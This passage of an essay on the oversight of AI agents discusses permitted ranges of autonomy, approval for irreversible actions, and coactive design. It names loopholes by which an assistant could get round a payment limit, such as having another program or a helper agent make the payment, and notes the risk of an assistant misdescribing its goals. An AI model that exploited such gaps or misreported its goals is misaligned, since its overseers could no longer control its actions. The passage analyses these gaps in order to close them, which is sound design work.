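The Austin selection rule could easily accommodate this. An agent already gives a framework a feasibility of 0 if it can't communicate with the other members, and it could do the same for any framework outside the range. The rule doesn't check the framework already in force, so the overseer would also have to make sure the agents start inside the range and leave any framework that a later change to the range rules out.

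A range has to specify who may decide, as well as which grades are allowed. If it only requires payments to be "command-driven", another program could order them, which is the same loophole as an AI operator with a level 1 payment agent. The range also has to cover subgoals. If the assistant directs a helper to book a hotel and the helper pays for the room, the assistant has in effect decided on a payment under the goal of arranging travel. The safest solution is to attach the limit to the action itself, so that the bank account accepts only payments the user has ordered. Otherwise the limit depends on the assistant describing its goals honestly and keeping an accurate record.

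The overseer must also decide what happens when a framework ends. Agents that can't communicate normally fall back on local autonomy, but the range set for payments doesn't allow it. If the user is away, nobody can decide about payments, and bills go unpaid until the user returns. This could lead to late fees, so the user might set a separate range for small regular bills that lets the assistant pay them on its own.

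Ranges needn't require much approval. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring a person's approval only for those would interrupt agents far less than requiring it for everything, if the agents or their tools could reliably recognise them. Anthropic advises against making humans approve every action, saying that this adds friction without necessarily improving safety. It sells the agents that such rules would slow down, but its data on experienced users give some support to the advice.

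Someone still has to write the ranges, and an assistant may have hundreds of goals. The overseer could write ranges for the goals that matter most and set one low maximum level for all the others.

### Dependence between people and machines

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object to levels of autonomy and to adjustable autonomy because they think both concentrate on who has control and who gets which task, and neglect how people and machines depend on one another while they work. Measuring autonomy separately for each task and situation, as Bradshaw had already argued for, doesn't remove the objection.

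An agent can be described on three separate dimensions. Self-sufficiency is how well it can do a task without help, self-directedness is how free it is to make its own decisions, and support for interdependence is its ability to help others and use their help. Barber and Martin's grades measure self-directedness, as does the later version of Sheridan and Verplank's levels. Increasing self-sufficiency or self-directedness doesn't make an agent a good partner. A robot that navigates well but can't accept a hint about a blocked corridor will waste time that a less independent robot would save.

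Johnson and colleagues pay particular attention to "soft" dependencies, where an agent could do without something, such as a colleague's message that they are running late, but would do better with it. In a small first study, twelve people in teams of two to eight searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. Each person could see only the room they were in. About 60% of what they said was updates on their progress or on what they had found, although they could have finished the task without these. As the order became more complicated, progress updates came to dominate.

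All the participants were human, and Johnson and colleagues didn't compare designs, so the study doesn't show that agents built this way perform better. It does identify communication that a record of authority leaves out, such as the convoy driver's warning about a closed road.

The framework accounts for some dependence, since a consensus can't decide without its members and a master relies on others to carry out its orders. But it includes no duty to inform or assist, and the Claude Code data suggest that informing and assisting are a large part of working with an agent. When Anthropic classified why the agent stopped to consult its user, only 11% of the stops were for approval or confirmation. Another 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, and 46% were to get test results, a clearer request, or missing passwords and access. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing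 technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

An overseer could add some of these duties to the permitted ranges. For example, the assistant might decide alone when a meeting takes place but have to tell the user whenever it moves one. Its grade would still be locally autonomous, and it would be at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale instead of 8, 9 or 10.
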